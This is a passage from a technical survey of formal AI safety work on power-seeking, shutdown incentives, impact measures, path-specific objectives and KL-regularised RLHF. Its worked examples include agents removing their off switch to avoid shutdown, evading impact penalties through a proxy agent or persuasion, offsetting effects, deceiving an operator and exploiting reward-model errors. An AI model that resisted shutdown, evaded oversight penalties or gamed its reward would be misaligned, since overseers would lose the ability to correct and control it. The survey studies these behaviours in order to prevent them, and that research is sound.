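These figures depend only on p(s'|s,a), which the constraint doesn't change, so empowerment stays the same. The constraint can change only the agent's estimate of it. The optimistic robot that expects a push to work 73% of the time would estimate its empowerment at the closed door as 0.90 nats. Fixing the dynamics lowers that estimate to the true value of 0.81 nats.

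But being able to influence its environment doesn't give an agent a motive to do so. This robot heads for the open door, where it has no empowerment, because its reward is highest there. Turner and colleagues also raise the technical objection that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon, and in one of their examples it keeps changing according to whether that horizon is even or odd. They also object that it gives two states equal scores when one offers more control over what happens along the way.

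Whether an agent seeks to influence its environment can depend on its objective. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared agents with different objectives in the same simulated world of two rooms, one empty and one containing two moving particles. Each agent sees only its immediate surroundings, can stop any particle in view, and receives no reward for a task. An agent trained to avoid surprising observations often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. An agent trained to gain information about the hidden state of the world found the particles and watched them. An agent trained with the paper's own method, which rewards it for keeping its beliefs about the world within a narrow range, looked for the particles and stopped them.

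All three agents faced the same transition dynamics, but only one took control of its surroundings. The experiment shows that an agent can have a strong motive to control its environment even when the dynamics are fixed. It doesn't show that agents acquire this motive by default, because the researchers designed the objective to produce it. Levine, whose tutorial sets out the constraint, is also an author of this paper.

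### Incentives as paths in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check whether such a motive can arise. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show what affects what. The nodes are the agent's decision D, the utilities U that the agent maximises, and features of the world. The paper's main example is a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions.

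The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a feature X if its influence on X matters for its utility. Formally, there must be a decision d for which every optimal policy π\* satisfies

E[U with X set to X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations],

where X_d is the value that X would have had if the agent had chosen d. Only X takes its value from d, and everything else follows from the decision that π\* actually makes. For the recommender, one compares clicks on the usual post with clicks on that same post from a user whose opinions a different post has shaped. If the numbers differ, changing the user's opinions is a means to more clicks.

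The graphical criterion is short. A diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path

D → … → X → … → U.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the diagram has no such path, no system that fits it has the incentive, and that if there is a path, at least one system that fits it does. A particular system may therefore lack the incentive even when there is a path, and the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive would be.

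The criterion matches the definition of influence-seeking used here quite well, because it excludes side effects. If every optimal policy changes X but X has no effect on utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X. A robot that locks the room at six because it was told to, and gains nothing from the door being locked, has no such incentive to control who gets in afterwards.

Everitt and colleagues contrast this incentive with the *value of control*, which is what an agent could gain if it could choose the rule that generates X. The recommender could gain from choosing the user's original opinions, but it has no instrumental control incentive over them because its posts can't change what the user thought beforehand. Free-dynamics inference resembles the value of control because the agent plans as if it could choose the rule that generates the next state. Fixing the dynamics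 removes that choice but doesn't change the arrows in the diagram. In the shutdown example, a path runs from the decision through the switch to the steps worked and on to the reward, with or without the constraint.

To remove the incentive, a designer has to break the path. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the original user predicts, which is a simple case of what later work calls a path-specific objective. In their terms, the fear that an advanced system might manipulate its overseer is a fear that it has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. Their theorems cover only a single decision, but they apply to a Markov decision process if one treats the choice of a whole policy as that decision.

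### The power-seeking theorems

A path in a diagram shows that an incentive is possible. Turner and colleagues ask how common such incentives are across different goals. They start with a Markov decision process that has finitely many states and actions but no specified reward function. The agent observes the state fully. Transitions may be random, but their probabilities stay fixed. Rewards depend only on the state, and the agent follows an optimal policy for whatever reward function it has.

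They define the *power* of a state as the average reward that an optimal agent could obtain from there, over a range of possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the optimal value, γ is the discount factor, and the subtraction removes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state has a power of ½, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

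Most of the results concern "most" reward functions in a specific sense. The rewards of any reward function can be reassigned among the states in various ways. A statement holds for most reward functions if, whichever function one starts with, at least as many of all the possible reassignments support it as oppose it.

The proofs rely on swapping rewards between places. Suppose going left leads to one place where the agent can stay, and going right leads to two. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the reward of the left-hand place with that of one of the right-hand places makes right the better choice. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues use this idea to prove the following.

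- If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions, at every discount rate.
- Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way. If the options in one region include a copy of those in the other, entering the region with more options is optimal at least as often.
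- When the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, it tends to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes, again provided that the larger contains a copy of the smaller.

The last result implies that most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to avoid shutdown, provided that the agent can't leave the shutdown state and could settle in other states instead. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its dynamics but discarding its score. Once a ghost catches the player, the game stays on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes.

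"At least half" is a weak form of "most", and Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the bound in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In the original paper's small example environment, the agent can settle in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and they prove that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the reassignments. They suggest that for Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

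These results hold the transition rule fixed and vary the rewards, so their agents already satisfy the constraint. Levine's formulation differs only in its entropy bonus, which matters less as the rewards grow. In a deterministic environment, where the theorems are easiest to apply, fixing the dynamics makes no difference.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the theorems. Learned policies are rarely optimal, and most real tasks hide part of the state. Irregular randomness can prevent one set of options from containing an exact copy of another. An optimal policy may depend on knowledge that no real agent has. For example, there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't know which ticket will win, so it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

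Optimal agents don't always seek power. In one small environment, going north gives access to three final states and a power of ¾, while going north-east gives access to only two of them and a power of ⅔. Yet north-east is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions, because it is the shorter way to those two states. The authors only conjecture that agents with long horizons will gather resources at the expense of others.

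### What the critics dispute

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad questioned the theorems, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) expanded the case. The later paper separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An argument for existential catastrophe needs the third claim, which is the strongest. The first claim doesn't imply the second. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too.

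In the shutdown example, the agent removes its switch because its reward counts only the steps it works. If the designer subtracted 3 from the reward whenever the agent removed the switch, plan B would be worth 6 and the agent would choose it only 37% of the time. So an agent with fixed dynamics can avoid actions like this, but the reason to avoid them has to come from its objective.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't show that a system would have dangerous goals. Avoiding shutdown matters to the argument for catastrophe mainly as an answer to people who say that we could simply turn a dangerous system off. Seeking power in Turner and colleagues' sense doesn't show dangerous goals either, since an agent might want to be in a better position to save the whales. This is a fair objection to using the theorems as an argument for catastrophe, but premise 3 still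 fails if an agent with fixed dynamics removes its off switch for any reason of its own, even a benign one.

A more awkward objection concerns counting states to predict behaviour. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and in which it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 97 states and the agent could settle in only three others, the reasoning that made shutdown unattractive would now imply that the agent goes to Dreamland for about 97% of the reassigned rewards. Thorstad argues that either agents would behave this way, which gives designers an easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland as much the same as being off, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

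The second horn seems right to me, or at least it identifies something the theorems can't supply. A modeller can split one state into a hundred without changing anything in the world, yet what counts as "most reward functions" changes with the split. The objection doesn't apply to the shutdown example, which involves no counting, only the consequences of one specified reward.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not those it would have if its rewards were swapped. Imagine an agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2. Most ways of swapping its rewards would make it avoid shutdown, but it will still shut itself down. One could reply that slightly different training might have produced the swapped rewards, so the agent was lucky to get the goals it has. Thorstad doubts this. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in theory have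 valued robbing her, yet it isn't mere luck that they don't.

Turner and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they reply that good rewards may be hard to specify. That could well be true, but the theorems contain no model of training, so we need evidence from trained systems to learn how often such systems will seek power.

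In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow concedes more to the sceptic's opponents, finding that rationality biases even an agent with randomly chosen desires towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving those desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but doubts that this leads to disempowering people, because a world with fewer other agents might offer fewer options, and because wanting to keep options is different from wanting to make them as secure as possible.

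The bias against chance depends on the fixed-dynamics constraint. Suppose an agent can choose Z for certain, W for certain, or a coin flip between X and Y, and the values it assigns to the four outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly from the same range. With no bias, it would choose the coin flip a third of the time. A reward-maximising agent with fixed dynamics chooses it 29% of the time, because averaging X and Y makes a very high value less likely. Without the constraint, an optimistic agent with high stakes counts only the better of X and Y, so it chooses the coin flip half the time. In this example, the constraint changes a preference for gambling into a mild preference for settling the outcome in advance.

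Gallow's second bias is open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more general difficulty that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Such an account is hard to give when the goals are vague or unknown. In a Markov decision process, though, the reward function defines the goal, so promoting it means raising expected reward, and removing the switch raises expected reward by 2.49 units.

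Tarsney replies to Gallow and Thorstad by dropping the assumptions about rewards that Turner and colleagues make. The agent moves through a decision tree and cares only about the final outcome. It chooses the branch at some points, and at others the branch is random with fixed probabilities, so the dynamics are fixed here too. Power is the range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

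An agent that survives usually counts as more powerful in this sense than one that doesn't. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could roughly reproduce it by doing nothing. Gallow warns that "power" can be defined so that its usefulness becomes a tautology. Tarsney concedes that these results are elementary but points out that we can learn something from them about what agents will risk.

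Most real choices, however, close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one to ½, leaving ⅙ for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, which guarantees it an acceptable outcome, while the second gives it only a ⅚ chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a ½ chance of that outcome instead of ⅓.

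The ambiguity shrinks as an agent comes close to being able to bring about any outcome it likes. An agent with nearly any goal would do better in that position, unless reaching it requires too great a sacrifice or the alternative is already very good. Tarsney therefore expects the results to have more predictive value for a system with a real chance of near-absolute power than for one with many rivals of similar strength.

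One agent's gain in power, in this sense, doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so obliging that any one of them could have whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. In the shutdown example, however, the operators do lose power, because plan B begins by removing their only means of stopping the agent.

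## Constraints on effects that do limit influence

The state divergence compares two predictions of what follows the same action, so it can be zero however much that action changes the environment. To measure influence, a divergence has to compare what happens when the agent acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

### Paying to change the odds

Todorov and Kappen's KL control makes that comparison. It has no separate actions. In each state x, the agent directly chooses u(x'|x), the probabilities of the next state. The *passive dynamics* p(x'|x) are the probabilities that would apply if the agent exerted no control. Each step costs

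c(x) + KL(u(x'|x) ‖ p(x'|x)),

where c(x) is the cost of being in state x. The agent can have any transitions that the passive dynamics don't rule out, but it pays for them by the nat.

Let the *cost-to-go* v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x onwards. Then

v(x) = c(x) + min over u of { E_u[v(x')] + KL(u‖p) }.

Apart from the sign, this is the trade-off in the free-dynamics backup, with −v in place of V, and the same proof gives the best u:

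u\*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')) / G(x), with G(x) = Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')).

The best control therefore multiplies each passive probability by exp(−v(x')) and rescales them to sum to 1. Substituting u\* back in and writing z for exp(−v) gives z(x) = exp(−c(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x'). This equation is linear in z, so it is far easier to solve than most control problems.

Optimistic inference produces the same distribution as KL control, but only as a prediction. Suppose a draught blows a closed door open half the time, and a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step that begins with the door closed. With two steps left and the door closed, a robot using KL control raises the chance that the door opens to 73%, for a KL penalty of 0.111 nats. A robot using optimistic inference predicts the same 73%, but the door still opens only half the time. KL control applies when an agent has the control over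 dynamics that Levine says agents usually lack.

If the divergence is zero, u equals p, and the draught alone determines whether the door opens. The robot then has no influence over the door, so it can't open it for anyone waiting in the corridor.

A real robot can't set transition probabilities directly. In *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen gave simulated robots only random motor commands and learned the passive dynamics from the recordings. They then solved for u\* and set each motor command in proportion to the gap between where the robot would go under u\* and where it would drift under p. In one task, this method swung up a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly.

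What counts as influence depends on the choice of passive dynamics. In the meeting-room table, a closed door stays closed if the robot waits. If waiting defines the passive dynamics, any action that might open the door has an infinite divergence. If choosing actions at random defines them, a closed door opens with probability 1/6, stays closed with probability 1/2 and locks with probability 1/3. The divergence is then 0.55 nats for pushing, 1.10 for turning the key and 0.69 for waiting, so waiting counts as more of an intervention than pushing. Kappen and colleagues use random moves as the passive dynamics in a task where the agent must shift a tower of four blocks to another position on a ring. Their solution moves the first block left or right with equal probability, since neither direction is better and favoring one would increase the divergence.

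KL control penalizes influence, but the penalty depends on how improbable a change is, not on how much it matters. Without control over its chance of shutdown, the software agent from the shutdown example works all ten steps 39% of the time. If it could control that chance, with a penalty of one unit of reward per nat, it would work all ten steps 94% of the time, with a total divergence of only 0.77 nats. The penalty is small because the agent is preventing something that probably wouldn't have happened anyway. At ten units of reward per nat, it would work all ten steps only 52% of the time, but a penalty that large also discourages useful changes.

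### When influence is no use to the agent

The idea behind the path criterion is that an agent has an instrumental goal of causing an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*).

In the fixed-dynamics backup, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')], any reason to seek influence must come from the second term. That term provides no such reason if it is the same for every action. This happens when actions don't affect later states, or when the reward ignores everything the actions affect, because V is then equal across the states the agent can choose between. If the objective covers a single step, the backup has no second term.

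Each of these conditions has the same effect on the free-dynamics backup, where the second term is ln E[exp V(s')]. The table shows the result of applying each one separately to the choice between working with the switch in place and using the first step to remove it.

| Change to the shutdown example | Chance of removing the switch, free dynamics | Chance of removing the switch, fixed dynamics |
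|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 92% |
| Removing the switch doesn't work | 27% | 27% |
| The agent earns the same whether it is on or off | 27% | 27% |
| Only the first step's reward counts | 27% | 27% |

In the last three rows, removing the switch only wastes a step, which loses the agent one unit of reward. The remaining 27% comes from the entropy bonus and falls below 0.01% if all the rewards are ten times larger. So an agent under the fixed-dynamics constraint may well not seek influence, but if so, the reason is one of these conditions, and an agent without the constraint would behave the same way.

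The conditions are easy to misjudge. A reward defined without reference to the meeting-room key can still depend on the key if it depends on access to the room tomorrow. A one-step objective helps only if the agent receives its reward before its influence can increase that reward. The recommender system that gained clicks by changing a user's opinions made a single decision, but the opinions changed before the user clicked. MONA also starts from a one-step objective. It trains a system to maximize only its immediate reward and adds an overseer's approval to make up for the lost foresight.

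These conditions would make most long tasks impossible if they applied to everything an agent does. Designers have therefore looked for weaker versions, which penalize some effects or remove the agent's incentive to cause particular ones.

### Charging for impact

An *impact measure* is a penalty for changing the world more than a task requires. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the objective as

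U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures the impact and μ sets the price. They put a ceiling on u but not on R, so that success at the task can't justify an unlimited impact. For comparison they use a world where nobody managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the activation signal crossing an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

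The KL divergence can't serve as R here. The AI is certainly on in one set of worlds and certainly off in the other, so the divergence is infinite before the AI has done anything. Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world by millions or billions of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is then the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of those facts:

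R = max |P(facts | on) − P(facts | off)|.

They hope that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of the facts. Only predictable changes should count as impact. If the AI serves an undecided voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this tips a close election, its impact is low because nobody could have foreseen the result.

Getting useful work out of such an AI is harder. One could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI helps. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe, because a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might make the AI dangerous without it ever having been useful. There may be no safe setting if the mere news that the AI had acted would affect economic policy or later AI research.

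One of their workarounds uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other, and each has to keep its impact low only in worlds where the other is off. The laser can't hit the asteroid with only one coordinate, so supplying one has little impact in those worlds. In the actual world, both are on and the laser hits. The scheme fails if they can observe each other, since each would then have to act on an assumption that it can see is false.

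### Choosing a baseline

An impact measure's *baseline* is the world it uses for comparison. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested several baselines in gridworlds, simulations on a small grid of squares, and found that a poorly chosen baseline creates bad incentives of its own.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone. But the sushi is uneaten in the starting state, and under two of the three penalties tested with this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

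The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Using this baseline lets the person eat. But in another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as impact for as long as it stays intact. With this baseline, many versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

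The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. It avoids both problems but can miss delayed effects. A vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate what would happen after the action and after inaction if the agent then did nothing. This still fails when doing nothing is harmful. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

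In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Flo describes a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding incentives for the agent to offset its effects. An agent with the stepwise baseline has no incentive to undo a delayed effect it has already set in motion. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that some offsetting is welcome. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again.

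### Measuring the distance from it

An impact measure also needs a way to say how far the world is from the baseline. Asking only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline treats one broken vase like a hundred, because both are irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of access over all states x:

d(s; s') = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s'; x) − R(s; x), 0).

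Here, s is the current state, s' is the baseline state, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly the agent can get from s to x.

In the meeting-room example, the penalty protects the robot's own access to states. Suppose R is multiplied by 0.9 for each step needed to reach a state, and the baseline is a closed door. Locking the door then has a penalty of 0.06, because the robot can unlock it again. Opening it has a penalty of 0.63, ten times as much, because the robot can't close an open door. Someone waiting in the corridor would surely consider locking the door worse. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value reaching them, which would help, but people would then have to supply the values.

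Relative reachability penalises only losses, so an agent can gain control without paying for it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in either direction. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with the task. If Q_i(s,a) is the most that the agent could earn under the i-th of them after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is

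Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|,

which they divide by a scaling factor and multiply by a weight λ. The idea is that an action with a large effect on many unrelated goals probably has a large effect on the one that the designer meant to specify. In their gridworlds, as few as five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent a side effect.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses so that it counts disabling the off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch increases what the agent could earn under nearly any reward function, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't count that increase. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues with the inaction baseline, versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalised only losses disabled an off switch, while versions that penalised changes in both directions did not. However, the two-sided penalty also discourages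 improvements to the world more than a losses-only penalty does, because improvements can change what an agent is able to do.

Even with the two-sided penalty, the simplest version of Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its off-switch. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. For an auxiliary reward of 1 per step while the agent is on, with their discount factor of 0.996, this gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. They suggest simulating several steps of inaction to correct this underestimate.

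A more capable agent might find other ways around the penalty. Naiff and Goel call relative reachability and attainable utility *indexical*, meaning they measure what this particular agent can do. They report Armstrong's argument that an agent can get around a penalty on gaining power by building a second agent that gains the power instead. Persuading a person to act for it might also work. A penalty on losing abilities is harder to evade this way, but an agent with enough power could have a large impact and still keep all its abilities.

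The agent also computes the penalty with its own model of the world, so an impact measure needs the fixed-dynamics constraint. Without it, the agent can avoid most of the penalty by making optimistic predictions. Suppose an action has an even chance of breaking a vase, with a penalty of 10 if it does. With fixed dynamics, the risk lowers the action's value by 5. With free dynamics, it lowers the value by only 0.69, because the agent predicts that the vase will survive. Naiff and Goel also worry that the agent might alter its model until its actions appear to have a low impact, which the constraint doesn't prevent.

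### Setting the price from experience

Impact measures leave the designer to choose μ or λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is running. They keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, which could be smaller AI models or simple safety checks. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

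U(s,a) − λ Σ |q_i(s,a) − q_i(s,a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own score for the action, q_i is the i-th overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious default such as doing nothing. After each action someone records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes to λ + η(ℓ − α). Here η sets the size of the adjustment and α is the average loss that the designer will tolerate. With a target of 5%, one full violation raises λ by as much as 19 harmless actions lower it.

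Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss converges to the target or below, even if an adversary picks the situations, provided that a large enough λ always makes the agent fall back on the default. In tests on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, weaker overseers used the method to constrain a stronger, adversarially misaligned agent. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games with ethical choices, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward. Violation rates closely matched the targets on both benchmarks.

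This answers Armstrong and Levinstein's question of how heavily to weight the penalty, at least for harms that people can observe and recover from. The method learns from violations, so it can't guarantee that the first one will be small. It also depends on what the overseers notice, since an action that changes none of their scores gets no penalty, however large λ becomes.

### Scoring an action as if a variable had run its natural course

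An impact measure penalizes influence, whereas a *path-specific objective* removes the reward for it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this kind of objective for *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy for an agent to harm by deliberate manipulation. For example, few people would want to specify which political beliefs a recommender system should encourage, so it seems better to give the system no incentive to change a person's beliefs.

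Let Z be the delicate variable and ā a default action. The objective scores an action a by

the reward that would follow from a if Z took the values it would have had under ā.

The agent's action can still raise this score by changing the rest of the world, but not by changing Z. In the causal diagram, the objective removes the arrows into Z from the agent's present and future actions and from the parts of the world those actions affect. This leaves no directed path from the decision through Z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

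In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path, because the objective removes only the motive to cause the fall.

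For the software agent, the delicate variable would be whether the operators switch it off. Accurate predictions give the agent a motive to remove the off switch. The path-specific objective takes this motive away by deliberately scoring removal as if shutdown still had a 10% chance, which makes removing the switch worth 5.51 and leaving it alone worth 6.51. This scoring breaks the fixed-dynamics constraint because shutdown is impossible in the agent's model once the switch is gone, so the divergence between the objective and the model is infinite.

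The designer has to estimate how Z would have behaved. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, writing a rule for how Z normally changes, or simply holding Z at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the action the agent is considering, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence Z. For effects over more than one time step, the designer can't find the right estimate from experiments alone and needs a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect.

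In a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, all three methods made users' interests drift less than ordinary training did, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra computing time. Some drift remained because users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations change their interests, and accurate ones show them the same topics more often.

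A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if Z is also *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove that a system is stable. They also note that deciding which parts of the world to protect is a moral choice, and that it's often unclear how to divide the world into variables.

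### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, try to design an agent that cannot gain reward by influencing the outside world. Their theoretical agent works in episodes and considers only the current episode's reward. Its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and types back observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward. The agent can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then it can earn no more reward in that episode. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *unambitious*.

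The agent also has to believe that the outside world is useless, and a well-designed room doesn't guarantee this. The operator's rewards are stored in computer memory. If nobody has ever tampered with that memory, the agent's experience fits two models equally well, one in which the reward is whatever the operator gave and one in which it is whatever the memory holds. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a favourable causal diagram doesn't by itself ensure good behaviour.

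Their solution is to make the agent prefer models that use little memory during an episode. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens uses less memory than one in which outside events affect the reward, because it doesn't need to track those events while the episode is running.

The safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. It also assumes that the agent gives the true environment some probability from the start and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, as the agent's preference for small models gets stronger, the probability that it eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The theorem gives no protection before the agent settles on them.

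Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the memory assumption is thin. They looked at successful programs on a public leaderboard of simulated control tasks and found that larger environments tended to need wider neural networks. The networks were 20 units wide for a task with two state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for two tasks with 24. These are comparisons between different tasks, whereas the assumption is about two models of the same room, one of which includes the outside world. The agent is impossible to build as described, since it would have to simulate the whole world under a vast number of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hope that practical systems can copy the design.

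The sealed room still contains the operator, whom the agent has an incentive to influence. It earns reward for answers that convince the operator, but these may contain errors the operator can't detect. Cohen and colleagues don't regard such deception as dangerous, because the designers can still adjust the system until it works. Yet an answer can have large effects once people outside act on it, even if the agent never aimed at those effects. Armstrong and Levinstein accept a similar risk when they exempt an AI's message from the impact penalty, and they warn that the message can still be very dangerous.

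### The constraints compared

| Constraint | What it compares | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dynamics | Predicted and modelled next states, given the same action | Plans that count on luck | Exact conditioning on success |
| KL control | Next-state probabilities with and without control | Changes too improbable to be worth their price | Useful changes, at the same price |
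| Low impact (Armstrong and Levinstein) | Probabilities of coarse facts with the AI on and never switched on | Predictable effects on those facts | Most visible work, unless the designer exempts it |
| Relative reachability | Access to states from the current state and from the baseline | Closing off the agent's own options | Useful but irreversible actions; gains in power remain free |
| Attainable utility | What the agent could earn on other goals after acting and after doing nothing | Gains and losses of ability | Improvements that change what the agent can do |
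| Calibrated oversight (Overman and Bayati) | Overseers' scores for an action and for a cautious default | Average losses above a chosen target | Reward from actions that the overseers flag; some violations still occur |
| Path-specific objective | The protected variable's course after the action and its natural course | The motive to use that variable | Reward that depends on changing it; side effects remain |
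| Sealed room (Cohen and colleagues) | No distributions; it cuts the link from the outside world to the current reward | The motive to shape the outside world, once the agent's model is harmless | Tasks that need outside action or planning across episodes |

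## Constraints that keep the agent close to a reference policy

Language model training has its own "KL constraint", which is easy to confuse with the state divergence. This constraint compares two policies rather than two predictions about the environment. The policy being trained, π, loses reward when its action probabilities differ from those of a *reference policy* π₀, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training.

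The standard setting is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then train the language model to write responses that score well. The reward model makes errors, and a language model that maximised the score alone might exploit them. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF therefore typically includes a penalty for departing from π₀:

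J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y is a whole response, r(y) is its reward and β is the reward subtracted per nat of divergence. The penalty is the action divergence from the earlier decomposition, with a pretrained model in place of the uniform prior. The state divergence hardly matters because a language model chooses one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the next state is just the old text plus that token. Each choice therefore has only one possible next state, which leaves no lucky transitions to assume.

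### The best policy for a single response

If one treats the whole response as a single choice, the optimum has a simple form. Let Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), summing over all responses, and define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The proof that produced the tilted distribution over next states works here too, and gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The last term is zero when π = π\* and lowers J otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. Tilting the distribution over next states assumed control the agent doesn't have, but the agent can choose its own response.

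Suppose a model has three possible replies to a question. The plain reply gets a reward of 1, the flattering one gets 2, and the third gets 5 because it exploits an error in the reward model.

| β | Plain reply | Flattering reply | Exploit | Divergence from π₀ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 |
| 5 | 55% | 43% | 2% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 27% | 48% | 25% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 9% | 90% | 3.83 |

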